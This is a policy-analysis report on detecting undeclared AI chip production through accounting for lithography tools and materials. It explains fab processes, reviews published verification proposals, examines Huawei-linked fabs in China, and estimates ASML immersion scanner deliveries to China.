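# Detecting undeclared AI chip production capacity through lithography tool and materials accounting

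## What an undeclared chip production line is

An undeclared chip production line is a set of machines that can make artificial intelligence (AI) chips and that its owner or host state has left out of a declaration under an international agreement. No such agreement exists. The idea is part of proposals to limit or oversee the most powerful AI systems, which mostly focus on AI chips, the specialised processors that developers use by the thousand to train and run AI models. These chips are physical objects that few companies make and that inspectors can count. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that secret production would make an accounting based on known chips misleading.

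A hidden line would still need lithography machines, hundreds of other tools, engineers and spare parts to keep them running, and a steady supply of chemicals. A small group of companies, mostly Dutch, Japanese and American, sells the most advanced of these goods, and they keep records of their sales. Tool and materials accounting would mean adding up what suppliers delivered to a country and comparing the total with what its declared lines hold and consume. No government or international body does this today to check a declaration.

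### One wafer through the fab

A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, which are discs of silicon 30 centimetres across in modern plants. One wafer holds a few dozen large AI chips or several hundred small ones. The fab builds all the chips on a wafer together, layer by layer, first the transistors and then the wiring that connects them.

A typical layer begins in a deposition tool, which lays a thin film of metal or insulator over the whole wafer. The wafer then moves to a track, a machine that spins a light-sensitive liquid called photoresist into an even coat and bakes it. A scanner then shines ultraviolet light through a mask carrying the layer's pattern, shrinks the image to a quarter of its size and prints it field by field across the wafer. One pass of one wafer through a scanner is an exposure. Back in the track, a developer fluid dissolves the resist where the light fell (or,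 with some resists, where it did not), and the remaining resist serves as a stencil. An etch tool cuts away the film in the gaps, usually with a plasma. Other machines strip off the resist, clean and polish the wafer, and measure whether the new layer lines up with the one below. The cycle then repeats for the next layer.

Companies that make chip production tools are called equipment makers. ASML, a Dutch company, leads the market for scanners. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes most of the tracks and competes with the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research in etch and deposition. KLA, also American, is strongest in measurement and inspection.

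An advanced wafer goes through this loop dozens of times and spends about three months in the fab. Capacity is therefore measured as a rate, usually in wafer starts per month, which is the number of wafers entering production each month. Large fabs start tens of thousands. In this report, a production line is a set of tools that can take a wafer from start to finish, in one fab or several connected buildings, so a warehouse containing only three scanners doesn't count. Anyone building a hidden line has to obtain every kind of tool in the loop, so a verifier can look for evidence of each kind separately.

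### Why immersion scanners are enough for AI chips

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing as a node, such as 7 nanometres (nm). Smaller numbers mean denser chips, although nothing on a 7 nm chip actually measures 7 nm. The limit on density comes mainly from the scanner. The finest detail it can print in one exposure follows a simple rule:

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

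The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a regular pattern. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k is a process factor that cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure.

An immersion scanner uses 193 nm deep ultraviolet light and prints through a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The water raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, which no lens could reach in air. The rule then gives a minimum half-pitch of about 36 nm, and fabs get to about 38 nm in practice. A scanner using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light works at 13.5 nm, and with the standard aperture of 0.33 it prints a half-pitch of about 13 nm. ASML is the only company that sells EUV scanners, and it has never shipped one to China. Immersion scanners are the most advanced type that China can import.

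The tightest wires in a typical 7 nm process repeat about every 40 nm, a half-pitch of 20 nm, which is too small for a single immersion exposure. Fabs therefore use multipatterning, in which they build one fine layer in several passes. The simplest version splits the pattern between two masks, each carrying every second line at a spacing of 80 nm, which a single exposure can print. The fab then exposes and etches once for each mask. In another version, the fab prints a coarse set of lines, deposits a thin film over them, and etches until the film remains only on the sides of each line. Removing the original lines leaves two thin lines for every one printed. Fabs do this twice, producing four lines for every one printed, to make the transistor fins of a 7 nm chip, which are spaced about 30 nm apart.

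Multipatterning is slow and wastes more chips than EUV does, but it works. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, ran its first 7 nm process without any EUV scanners and used it to make Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020. Multipatterning would also help a verifier, because each extra pass uses more scanner time, more etching and deposition, and often more photoresist. A manufacturer making 7 nm chips without EUV therefore has to buy more equipment and materials per wafer than one using it.

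### What states would declare

Suppose a group of states agreed to declare every production line able to make AI chips at 7 nm or better. Each declaration would give the site, the tools and the capacity in wafer starts, and a verifier (an international body or the other states) would check it. Baker (2023) assumed a similar obligation in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* to see whether arms control methods could carry over to AI. In that hypothetical treaty, states report the location, specifications and unique identifiers of their cutting-edge AI chips "and of the machines that make them".

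A declaration can fail in two ways. It is correct if everything on the list is true, and complete if nothing is missing from the list. The two words come from nuclear safeguards, and they call for quite different work. Say a state declares four lines with 40 immersion scanners between them. Inspectors visit, find 40 scanners with the right serial numbers, and confirm that the declaration is correct. They have learned almost nothing about a fifth line somewhere else. Now say that supplier records show 52 scanners delivered to the country. Twelve need explaining. They may sit in fabs that make other kinds of chip, or in a scrapyard, but the verifier has a definite question to put, and it is a question about completeness. (The numbers are invented.)

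Completeness is the much harder property to establish. Harack and colleagues argue that a state can easily show what it has but can hardly show that it has nothing else. If an activity depends on an input whose total quantity is known, they argue, each unit that the verifier can trace to a declared use reduces the maximum possible size of any undeclared activity. Their argument concerns computing power, but it should hold at least as well for scanners, which are much bigger than chips and far fewer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates checking declared uses of chips in data centres from ruling out undeclared ones, but it does not cover fabs.

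### Three ways to make chips in secret

In an appendix on how states might verify accounts of AI chips, Baker describes three ways to produce chips secretly and different checks for each.

| Route | What stays hidden | Checks on Baker's list |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reported output | Chips from machines that the state has declared | Instruments on the machines or their power supply; a watch on the fab's purchases of materials; continuous monitoring of its gates |
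| Undeclared machines in a declared fab | Tools, possibly in a secret room | Inspections that look for extra machines; comparison of the building with its declared design; a watch on purchases of tools and materials; monitoring of the gates |
| An undeclared fab | The whole site | Satellites and other national intelligence; a watch on sales by fab suppliers; challenge inspections of suspect places |

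Under-reported output is mainly a failure of correctness. The state declares its machines but lies about how much it uses them, so a count of tools would not reveal the extra output, though photoresist purchases might. Undeclared machines and undeclared fabs, the subject here, are failures of completeness. These categories can overlap. A few undeclared scanners hidden behind a wall in a declared fab could share the fab's etch and deposition tools, raising output without forming a separate production line.

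Most of the checks in the table require a known or suspected location. Inspectors can monitor the gates only of a fab they have found, and a challenge inspection starts from suspicion about a particular place. Satellites are also used to search for sites. Supplier monitoring starts from quantities, so a verifier can learn that a dozen scanners are unaccounted for before anyone knows where to look. That makes it a natural first step, but it isn't sufficient, because a missing quantity doesn't prove much until it leads to a building.

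Baker also mentions that an owner could evade tool records by sending an old machine for destruction and diverting it on the way. Inspectors in this scheme therefore watch machines being destroyed.

Baker judges that the checks for undeclared machines, combined with instruments in the fabs and inspections further downstream, appear able to catch an attempted violation at least 90 percent of the time. The appendix gives no calculation for this figure, which Baker bases on the number of overlapping checks and the good record of similar methods in nuclear arms control. Baker notes one exception to that record, an early safeguards system that concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Baker presents the scheme as an illustration of what could be done, not a policy recommendation.

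### What the published proposals say about tools and materials

Other writers have also proposed watching the suppliers, because the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow. Scher and Thiergart (2024) give the fullest list of measures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They suggest a register of key production sites, documents that follow each component from owner to owner, and intelligence work to find plants missing from the register. They also suggest that intelligence agencies and an international body track the major inputs, "from raw materials to EUV machines, to clean room components". They rate the feasibility of this tracking as medium and estimate that it would take one to three years to prepare. They are unsure whether the raw materials are specific enough to AI for tracking to make sense, and they leave the many details to future work.

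*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives only one line each to watching for the construction of new fabs, controlling equipment and materials, and inspecting fabs. It rates the first as technically ready and the other two as needing significant effort. Eight months earlier, Scher and Thiergart had given physical inspection of fabs their top rating, with less than a year of preparation. The scales differ a little, and Scher worked on both papers, so the gap probably reflects the roughness of such ratings more than any change in the facts.

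EUV machines are the standard example of a tool worth tracking. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking such critical components would probably make it feasible to prevent covert chip production for years. That seems right for the most advanced nodes, since only one company sells EUV machines and they are enormous. But tracking them would not reveal a 7 nm line built on immersion scanners, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has made 7 nm chips for Huawei without EUV. Immersion scanners are harder to track because there are many more of them, and most are used to make ordinary chips for phones, cars and computer memory.

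*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes using customs records to follow goods across borders. Analysts would look for unexplained movements of critical hardware, equipment or raw materials, especially imports far beyond what a region's declared facilities need. Tool accounting follows the same logic, though the paper's worked example is a surge in imported AI processors. The paper lists "local manufacture of chips" among the ways to defeat the method. A state with a hidden production line would not need to import the processors, so analysts would have to check imports of chipmaking tools instead. In a passage on inspecting fabs, the paper suggests that floor area or the number of lithography machines could put an upper bound on a site's output. It does not explain how to estimate chip output from the number of machines, and the passage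 concerns sites that inspectors have already entered.

The most formal text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California that wants a halt to the development of AI more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) devotes an article to chip production. A technical body would coordinate the monitoring of chip plants "and key inputs to chip production", with the stated aim of preventing an unmonitored supply chain. The monitoring would also cover the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, and the packaging that joins the two. Production would stop wherever monitoring is not feasible. Sales of AI chips between member states would have a presumption of approval, but sales of the equipment to make them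 would require a consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The rule for equipment is stricter because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, whereas a tool can keep producing them for many.

The draft article deliberately leaves the monitoring methods, and the precise definitions of AI chips and the plants that make them, in square brackets, to be set out in an annex that nobody has written. Those definitions would matter because a later paragraph lets members trade equipment for other advanced chips without restriction. The same immersion scanner can print AI processors and phone chips on the same day, so a member could freely buy scanners for phone chips and then use them to make AI chips.

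Newer work studies the integrity of chips instead. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines how a buyer or treaty partner could trust that nobody has tampered with a chip during its design or manufacture, a question that arises even when every fab is declared. None of the proposals includes estimates of how many scanners a line of a given size needs, how much photoresist it uses in a month, or what size of discrepancy in the accounts would be significant.

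### Accounting with and without consent

Harack and colleagues distinguish unilateral verification, which a state can do without the cooperation of the state it is watching, from cooperative verification, in which the watched state takes an active part. Tool and materials accounting can be done either way, but the two approaches differ in what they can find.

In the unilateral form, the supplier states act alone. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States could require their companies to report every tool they deliver, by serial number, and every shipment of photoresist, and could pool these reports with export licences and customs data. Wasil and colleagues suggest Blue Lantern as a model. Under this programme, the US State Department checks arms exports before it grants a licence, before the goods ship and after they arrive. They class this kind of tracking among the methods that need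 no approval from the state under suspicion, but the check after arrival takes place on foreign soil and needs at least the buyer's cooperation. Without that check, a supplier state knows what it sold and to whom, but may not know where a machine is years later, after it has been resold. It also has no sales records for tools that the other country makes for itself.

The cooperative form fills in the missing information because the inspected state hands over its own list of machines, inspectors read the serial numbers off them, and fabs open their records of stocks and consumption. But a competent visitor can learn a good deal about a fab's process from the mix of tools on its floor, and chipmakers guard that knowledge closely. States might accept such visits as part of a wider bargain, but there is no reason to expect them to do so otherwise.

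Consent also affects who will believe the result. According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues, one weakness of national intelligence is that third parties find it hard to verify. A tally that three supplier states compiled from their own companies' books would have the same weakness, and a government accused on that basis could dispute the figures.

The unilateral form also lacks a declaration to subtract from deliveries. Supplier states would know what was delivered, but would have to use company reports, satellite images and the trade press to estimate what a declaration would have told them. Anyone estimating the capacity of Huawei-linked fabs in China now faces the same problem.

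## How Huawei-linked fabs in China came to light

Huawei makes phones and telecoms equipment and designs the Ascend series of AI chips. The United States put the company on an export control list in 2019 and then increasingly restricted its access to foreign chips and chipmaking technology. Since then, a group of fabs that outsiders link to Huawei has emerged in China, most of them under other names. These fabs don't count as undeclared, because China has never agreed to declare its production lines. But their backers have said little about them, so they are a case for studying how outsiders learn about such plants and whether suppliers' records could have revealed them sooner.

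### The network in late 2026

The best evidence on who bought tools comes from the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which in 2025 published findings from sales data it had requested from the five leading equipment makers. The most detailed account of the state of the fabs in 2026 is American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), which relies heavily on unnamed industry sources. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025) summarises a Financial Times investigation of sites in Shenzhen, where Huawei is based. The rough account that follows draws on these sources and some shorter reports.

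| Fab or company | Location | Owner on paper | Reported purpose | Reported status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC's advanced lines | Shanghai | SMIC, a listed company with state shareholders | 7 nm-class chips for Huawei and others | Volume production | Strong |
| Pengxinwei (PXW) | Shenzhen | Shenzhen city government | Logic chips (processors); node disputed | Preparing for commercial production | Strong on site and owner, weak on node |
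| Pengxinxu (PST or PXX) | Shenzhen | Shenzhen city government | Older logic chips | New fab by 2024; output unknown | Strong on site and owner, weak on purpose |
| SwaySure | Shenzhen | Shenzhen city government | Memory chips | First fab built; larger one reported | Strong on first fab, weak on second |
| SiEn | Qingdao | State-linked company | Power chips | Large tool buyer; output unknown | Strong on tool purchases, moderate on Huawei link |
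| Lines attributed to Huawei itself | Shenzhen and Dongguan | Unclear | 7 nm phone and AI chips | No confirmed volume production | Moderate on sites, weak on output |

SMIC is the only company in the table known to make AI chips in volume. It has two fabs in Shanghai, SN1 and SN2, set up for 7 nm and below. American Affairs estimates that SMIC has enough ASML scanners to run about 35,000 wafers a month in each, which is a measure of tool capacity, not actual output. The journal thinks the total could approach 100,000 by the end of 2026, but that forecast depends on new capacity at Huawei's fabs and at Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker. Customers want more than SMIC can make. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes the shortage as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design skill. In August, *SMIC posts record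 $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reported that SMIC had run at 93.7 percent of capacity in the previous quarter and called it China's only 7 nm-class foundry. Because a foundry makes chips for other companies, that description does not rule out Huawei having a small line of its own.

The sources disagree about what kind of chips PXW makes, which is the point that would matter most to a verifier. The House committee describes it as a maker of advanced logic chips, such as those used for AI, while TrendForce's summary lists it among the makers of older ones. According to American Affairs, PXW is trying to establish a 14 nm line as a step towards 7 nm, and yields are still a problem. These accounts may describe different stages of the same plan. The sources agree on PXW's location and ownership, but no outsider can say with confidence what it can make.

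Accounts of Huawei's own plant in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen, also conflict. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* said in 2025 that the plant was already operating. TrendForce, summarising the same Financial Times report, said it was at least a year from full operation, partly because Huawei planned to use untested Chinese tools. The later date looks right, since in 2026 American Affairs still described 7 nm production at Huawei's Shenzhen complex as yet to begin. The journal counts two Huawei facilities in Shenzhen and one in Dongguan, a neighbouring city.

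The newest addition is a memory plant in Shenzhen that Huawei, SwaySure and the Chinese government were building together, according to *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, July 2026). DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers, and stacks of it form the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. it-daily's *China's Memory Manufacturing Push* gives a planned capacity of 140,000 wafer starts a month, twice the estimate for SMIC's two advanced fabs. The evidence is thin because nobody has independently confirmed the plan and many of the technical details trace back to a single account on the social network X, according to a summary in Slashdot's *Is Huawei Building Its Own DRAM Fab?*

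Totals for the whole network deserve similar caution. In May 2025 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, relayed a South Korean count of seven companies with 11 fabs under Huawei's direct or indirect control. In July 2026 TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* also gave the figure 11, which it took from another website. The match is weak confirmation if both articles' figures come from the same source.

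### Registers, satellites, sources and teardowns

In November 2020, the Los Angeles Times (2020) reported that Huawei planned a plant that would start with 45 nm chips and move to 28 nm by the end of 2021 and 20 nm by late 2022. Its information came from engineers and executives who knew the project.

The wider network became a big story in August 2023, when Bloomberg reported a warning from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group. According to Business Recorder's *Huawei is building secret network for chips, trade group warns* (2023), the association said Huawei had acquired at least two existing plants and was building three more, with an estimated $30 billion from the state. In Fox Business' *Huawei building secret chip network to dodge US sanctions*, the association pointed out that several news outlets had reported these developments months before,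 so calling the network "secret" was an exaggeration.

The House Select Committee found from corporate data that one investment company belonging to the Shenzhen government owns the fabs PXW, PST and SwaySure, as well as SiCarrier, which makes chip production tools. Huawei does not appear as the owner of any of the four. The argument that it directs them rests on evidence such as shared staff and technology, investment, and the chips that the fabs make for it. Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production* reports that Huawei has denied any connection with SiCarrier or SwaySure, and TechRadar reports its denial that the wider network exists.

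The Financial Times compared satellite images of Guanlan from 2022 and April 2025 and found three new plants. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China* quotes the newspaper's account of its method, which combined the images with visits near the sites and interviews with several people familiar with the matter. The images showed that the plants shared a distinctive style and had gone up quickly, but the claim that Huawei was behind all three came from the people interviewed. Satellite images are good evidence that a building exists, but they don't identify its owner, and a fab for 7 nm processors looks much like a fab for memory.

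Chip teardowns work in the opposite direction, from product to factory. Analysts buy a device, open the chip and examine its structures under a microscope, then compare them with known manufacturing processes. Huawei launched its Mate 60 Pro phone on 29 August 2023, as CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* recounts, and the research firm TechInsights soon found that SMIC had made its processor with a 7 nm process. The IET, a British engineering institution, reported the finding alongside the trade group's warning from a few weeks earlier. Koc and Hawkins (2024), in *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor in Huawei's new premium smartphone*, cited people who said that SMIC had made the processor with tools from Applied Materials and Lam Research.

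TechInsights has done the same with newer phones. Bloomberg Government's *China's Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025) covers TechInsights' analysis of the Kirin 9030 processor, which SMIC made with an improved process called N+3. Some publications have described N+3 as a 5 nm process, but *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) calls it 7 nm-class. A treaty that set its threshold by node names alone would be open to the same disagreement.

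A teardown cannot show how many wafers a fab runs, or in which building. Analysts also have to be able to buy the chip, and a state could keep the output of a hidden line inside its own data centres. A Huawei design does not prove that a Chinese fab made the chip, either. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reports that Huawei obtained thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC through intermediary companies. China's commerce ministry later put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entities List over its reporting on such chips, according to American Affairs. The journal also reports that China's chip industry association told its members in 2024 to be careful when talking to foreigners. Public evidence of this sort may therefore become scarcer when verifiers want more of it.

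### What the equipment makers' customer lists contained

The five equipment makers had a much more direct view, because they were selling to these fabs. The House committee asked ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA for data covering their fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. It then compared each company's 30 largest customers in China. Eight names appeared on all five lists, and the US government had placed five of those eight under restrictions by early 2025:

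- SMIC's Beijing company
- SwaySure
- PST
- SiEn
- YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory

PXW appeared on two of the lists. Four of the equipment makers also had other SMIC companies among their top customers, including ones in Shanghai and Shenzhen.

The United States added three of the five companies, SwaySure, PST and SiEn, only in December 2024 to its Entity List of foreign organisations to which American companies usually need a licence to export. Suppliers in three countries therefore had records of these fabs as major customers before the United States restricted them. A government that had pooled those records would have had the companies' names and, presumably, delivery addresses. It might not have learned of their links to Huawei, because the records show who bought a machine but not who directs the buyer.

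SwaySure has the clearest dates for measuring the delay before a US listing. It was founded in March 2022 with registered capital of 5 billion yuan, about $745 million, and Chinese state media named the Shenzhen government as its sole owner. In June 2022 EqualOcean reported that SwaySure had hired Yukio Sakamoto, the former president of the Japanese memory maker Elpida. The US listed the company 30 months after that report. The leaders of the House committee named PST and SiEn in a letter to the Commerce Department in October 2024, two months before those companies were listed, though the press may have reported their links to Huawei earlier.

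SMIC has been on the list since December 2020. American Affairs dates PXW's listing to December 2024, but the committee's date of December 2022 is more likely, since in October 2024 Patel and colleagues already described PXW as listed.

The start of tool purchases is harder to date because the committee's rankings combine three years and do not show when each fab placed its first order. Patel and colleagues, who write for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that Huawei's network spent effectively nothing on foreign tools in 2022 and $7.3 billion in 2024. They estimate that spending grew 27 percent in 2024, which implies about $5.7 billion in 2023. If these estimates are right, large-scale buying began one to two years before the December 2024 listings.

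| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| First reports of a planned Huawei chip plant | November 2020 |
| Press coverage of SwaySure | June 2022 |
| Large-scale tool buying by the network (estimate) | 2023 |
| Trade group's warning about the network | August 2023 |
| SwaySure, PST and SiEn join the Entity List | December 2024 |

These delays are weak evidence of how fast a verifier could detect a fab. The US government may have known about the fabs for some time before it acted, and a listing requires a legal case and political approval as well as information.

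The sales data also show Lam Research's Chinese revenue shifting from companies already under US restrictions to companies that would soon be restricted, a pattern that a customer list alone could miss. Companies restricted at the time of sale accounted for 29 percent of that revenue in 2023 and 7 percent in 2024. Counting every company that the US had restricted by February 2025, the share rose from 39 to 59 percent. The difference between the two measures is the share from companies restricted only after the sale, which rose from about 10 percent to about 52 percent. The committee suspects that new companies were taking the place of those already restricted. It says that it did not look for illegal activity and accuses none of the equipment makers of breaking the law.

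Patel and colleagues likewise complain that China can set up new companies faster than regulators can list them. This is a serious problem for export controls aimed at named companies. It would matter less to a verifier counting machines across a whole country, because a scanner sold to a new company still counts toward the national total.

The committee and SemiAnalysis both argue for tighter export controls, which is a reason to treat their claims about Huawei's hidden role with caution. The customer rankings are more reliable because they came from the equipment makers, although the committee accepted the companies' figures as accurate. Some of the committee's recommendations would also help with accounting. It wants equipment makers to sell only to the final user, notify the US government of exports and fit tools with location tracking.

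### Hidden sites and hidden purposes

Most of the Huawei-linked fabs are in plain view, but their owner or purpose is unclear. Press coverage tends to call all of them secret, a word that also covers sites nobody outside knows exist. SwaySure announced itself, hired a famous executive and bought tools under its own name. PXW and PST have registered owners and large buildings on the edge of a city of many millions.

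A hidden owner would matter much less under an agreement between states than it does under export controls, because China would have to declare PXW's line if it could make AI chips, whether Huawei or the city of Shenzhen was in charge. A hidden purpose would still matter a great deal, because a state could describe a fab as a plant for memory or 28 nm chips and leave it off the list of lines able to make AI chips. The verifier would then know where the fab was but would have to work out what its tools could do.

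The fabs attributed to Huawei itself come closest to being hidden sites, especially the one in Dongguan, about which there is little reliable public information. They are also harder to identify from supplier records. American Affairs reports that they contain some ASML machines that were shipped in 2023 and 2024 and bought through various channels, probably including front companies. ASML's records would then show the right number of machines in China but list the wrong customer and perhaps the wrong address.

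These examples are a biased sample because they include only fabs that outsiders found. They show that a large fab can be hard to keep secret when a company builds it in a city, hires from competitors and sells the chips in phones, but not how many smaller or more careful projects have gone unnoticed. The companies were also trying to get around export controls, so they had reason to look harmless to suppliers but less reason to hide their buildings.

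### The wafer bridge

A verifier that knows every building and its stated purpose still has to decide where one production line ends and the next begins. This is difficult at two neighbouring SMIC fabs. Patel and colleagues describe an enclosed bridge between them, with an automated overhead track that can carry wafers from one to the other in clean air. They write that the two buildings are effectively one fab for production purposes.

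US export rules treated the two buildings as separate facilities. In October 2024, when the article appeared, one was on the Entity List and worked on advanced chips. The other's stated purpose was to run only older processes, and it could import many tools that the first could not. A wafer could in principle start in the restricted building, cross the bridge for an etching step on a newly imported machine, and come back. Patel and colleagues present no direct evidence that this happened, but they ask whether readers believe that the two buildings share nothing.

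A declaration should treat the two buildings as one production line, since the bridge connects their tools. In a hypothetical case where the advanced building has 10 immersion scanners and its neighbour has 20, a state that declares only the first building could list every serial number correctly and still omit two-thirds of the scanners available to the line. A better rule would require the state to list every tool that a wafer can reach without leaving the connected clean space.

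Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis point to Pengjin High-Tech, a start-up that was building a fab across the street from PXW. It was not on the Entity List in October 2024 and could import nearly all advanced Western tools. Nobody has reported a bridge between the two fabs, but fabs can also move wafers between buildings in sealed boxes, though this takes time and risks contamination. They can move the tools as well. Patel and colleagues conclude that regulators should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable. A verifier would then start by counting the scanners in the whole country and work out which of them could serve an AI chip line.

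## Counting the lithography machines in a country

Immersion scanners are the easiest tools on a 7 nm production line to count, because very few companies make them and they sell in small numbers. ASML's annual report (2025) lists sales of 131 immersion scanners worldwide in 2025, at an average price of nearly €79 million. Fabs buy etch and deposition tools in much larger numbers and from more companies, some of them Chinese.

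Nikon, of Japan, is the only other commercial supplier. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* gives ASML 98.7 percent of the immersion market in 2024 and Nikon 1.3 percent. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, puts ASML's share of shipments at 90 percent. If both figures refer to units, Nikon sold between two and 14 machines that year. A verifier would still need Nikon's sales records, since 14 scanners are enough to matter. Chinese companies are testing their own immersion scanners but, as far as outsiders know, have not reached volume production.

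Scanners also leave a good paper trail. Each one has a serial number, fills a small room and travels in several crates. ASML tests most of its machines before shipping them and again after installation in the customer's fab. The second test, called the site acceptance test, ties the serial number to a specific building and date.

### The tool ledger

A tool ledger is a record of every tool delivered to a country, by serial number, with its location and status. For scanners, it would rest on a simple identity:

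machines present = machines at the start + deliveries + domestic production − exports − machines scrapped − machines dismantled for parts

Deliveries include second-hand machines from abroad. A sale between two fabs in the same country changes a machine's address but not the total. Suppose a country starts with 100 scanners, receives 30, makes none, exports two, scraps three and takes one apart for parts. It should have 124. If its declarations account for 118, the verifier has six machines to find. (The numbers are invented.)

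Suppliers can document deliveries, but often only the owner knows what happened to a machine that has left service. A state with a hidden production line would have reason to overstate how many machines it had scrapped or dismantled. Any error in the starting count would also carry over into every later year. To get that count right, a verifier would need to either inspect every declared fab or obtain sales records going back to 2004, when ASML shipped its first immersion scanner.

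Each entry in the ledger would need roughly the following information.

| Information | Why a verifier needs it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Maker, model and serial number | To avoid counting a machine twice | Equipment maker |
| Upgrades since delivery | An old model may perform like a newer one | Equipment maker, owner |
| Buyer and final user | To expose purchases through intermediaries | Equipment maker, export licensing office |
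| Delivery date and address | To know where to start looking | Equipment maker, customs |
| Date and place of the site acceptance test | To confirm that someone installed the machine | Equipment maker, owner |
| Present location and status (running, idle, stored or dismantled) | To compare with the declaration | Owner |
| Date and method of the last check | To judge how stale the entry is | Verifier |
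| Serial number of the attached coater track | To compare with a second company's records | Owner, track maker |

### An estimate for China

There is no public record of China's scanners, but two sets of figures give a fair estimate of recent deliveries. ASML publishes its worldwide sales by type of machine, and the House Select Committee on the CCP obtained China's share of those sales, counted in machines, for 2022 to 2024. Multiplying the two gives the number of immersion scanners ASML sold to China in each of those years, to within about one machine.

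| Year | ASML's immersion sales worldwide | China's share | Machines sold to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 81 | Not published | About 13 (a remainder, explained below) |
| 2022 | 81 | 26% | 21 |
| 2023 | 125 | 45% | 56 |
| 2024 | 129 | 70% | 90 |
| 2025 | 131 | Not published | About 85 (estimated from revenue) |

The 2025 estimate is harder to make. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* says that China bought 41 percent of ASML's tools in 2024 and 33 percent in 2025, and describes both figures as shares of units. The 2024 figure conflicts with the committee's finding that China took 59 percent of ASML's lithography machines that year.

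The percentages from Tom's Hardware are almost certainly shares of revenue. The committee's shares imply that in 2024 China bought 90 immersion scanners and about 157 dry ones, which print through air and handle the less demanding layers. At ASML's average prices, those machines would have cost about €8.8 billion, or 40 percent of ASML's revenue from machines. Adding a few measurement tools would bring the share to 41 percent. The close match also supports the committee's figure of 70 percent for immersion scanners.

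On this reading, China spent about €8.1 billion on ASML's machines in 2025. At the average price, that was enough for 103 immersion scanners if China bought nothing else, or 70 if it also bought every dry scanner and measurement tool ASML sold that year. Assuming that China's share of the dry scanners was about the same as in 2024, and that it bought some measurement tools, it would have bought about 85 immersion scanners. The true figure could be higher, because export rules limited China to ASML's older and presumably cheaper immersion models.

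In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted exports to China of ASML's most advanced immersion scanners, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i. In the committee's data, Chinese orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero in 2024, while orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled. If deliveries followed the same pattern, and nearly all of the 2024 machines were 1980i models, then a little over 30 of the 56 machines sold to China in 2023 were also 1980i models, and most of the rest were newer. This is a rough guess, since a fab can order a scanner long before it arrives. The 1980i can also make 7 nm chips, so a verifier would have to count it as well as the newer models.

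It is too early for a 2026 figure. Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML posts bumper profits, eyes bright AI future* (2026) reported in January that ASML expected its China sales to "decline significantly" this year. In October, however, the Chinese finance portal 中财网 reported in *ASML 26Q3业绩爆表 光刻机供不应求扩产再提速* (2026) that ASML's revenue from mainland China had more than doubled between the second and third quarters. ASML's forecasts for China have been too low before. According to the committee, ASML's chief executive expected China to provide "a bit over 25%" of machine revenue in 2025, below the eventual 33 percent. ASML acknowledges in *Financial performance* that its business in China that year was stronger than it had anticipated.

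### Why the published totals disagree

The AI Futures Project says that China imported about 180 deep ultraviolet machines between 2021 and 2024. This total is consistent with a count of immersion scanners, but not of all deep ultraviolet machines, since China bought about 247 of those in 2024 alone. The table gives 167 immersion scanners for 2022 to 2024, which leaves 13 for 2021, or 16 percent of ASML's immersion sales that year. That share is plausible, but it does not independently confirm the total of 180, because the 2021 entry is calculated from that total.

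AEI estimates that China acquired close to 90 immersion scanners in 2024, using the same multiplication as the table. It also refers to an existing fleet of "several hundred", without giving a source. The table adds up to about 265 machines for 2021 to 2025. Estimating the whole fleet requires adding the scanners that arrived earlier and subtracting any that have left service. A fleet of 300 to 400 at the end of 2025 seems reasonable, though the number of older machines is guesswork.

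ASML's own older figure of 1,400 machines in China is much larger because it includes every type of scanner as well as measurement tools. Many of those machines cannot print the fine layers of a 7 nm chip, so the figure is a poor measure of the country's capacity to make AI chips.

All these estimates cover machines in China, whoever owns them. ASML assigns its sales to the country where the customer's facilities are, so the Chinese total includes scanners in foreign-owned fabs such as TSMC's in Nanjing and SK Hynix's in Wuxi. These scanners belong in a national ledger, but a verifier could ask TSMC or SK Hynix about them directly.

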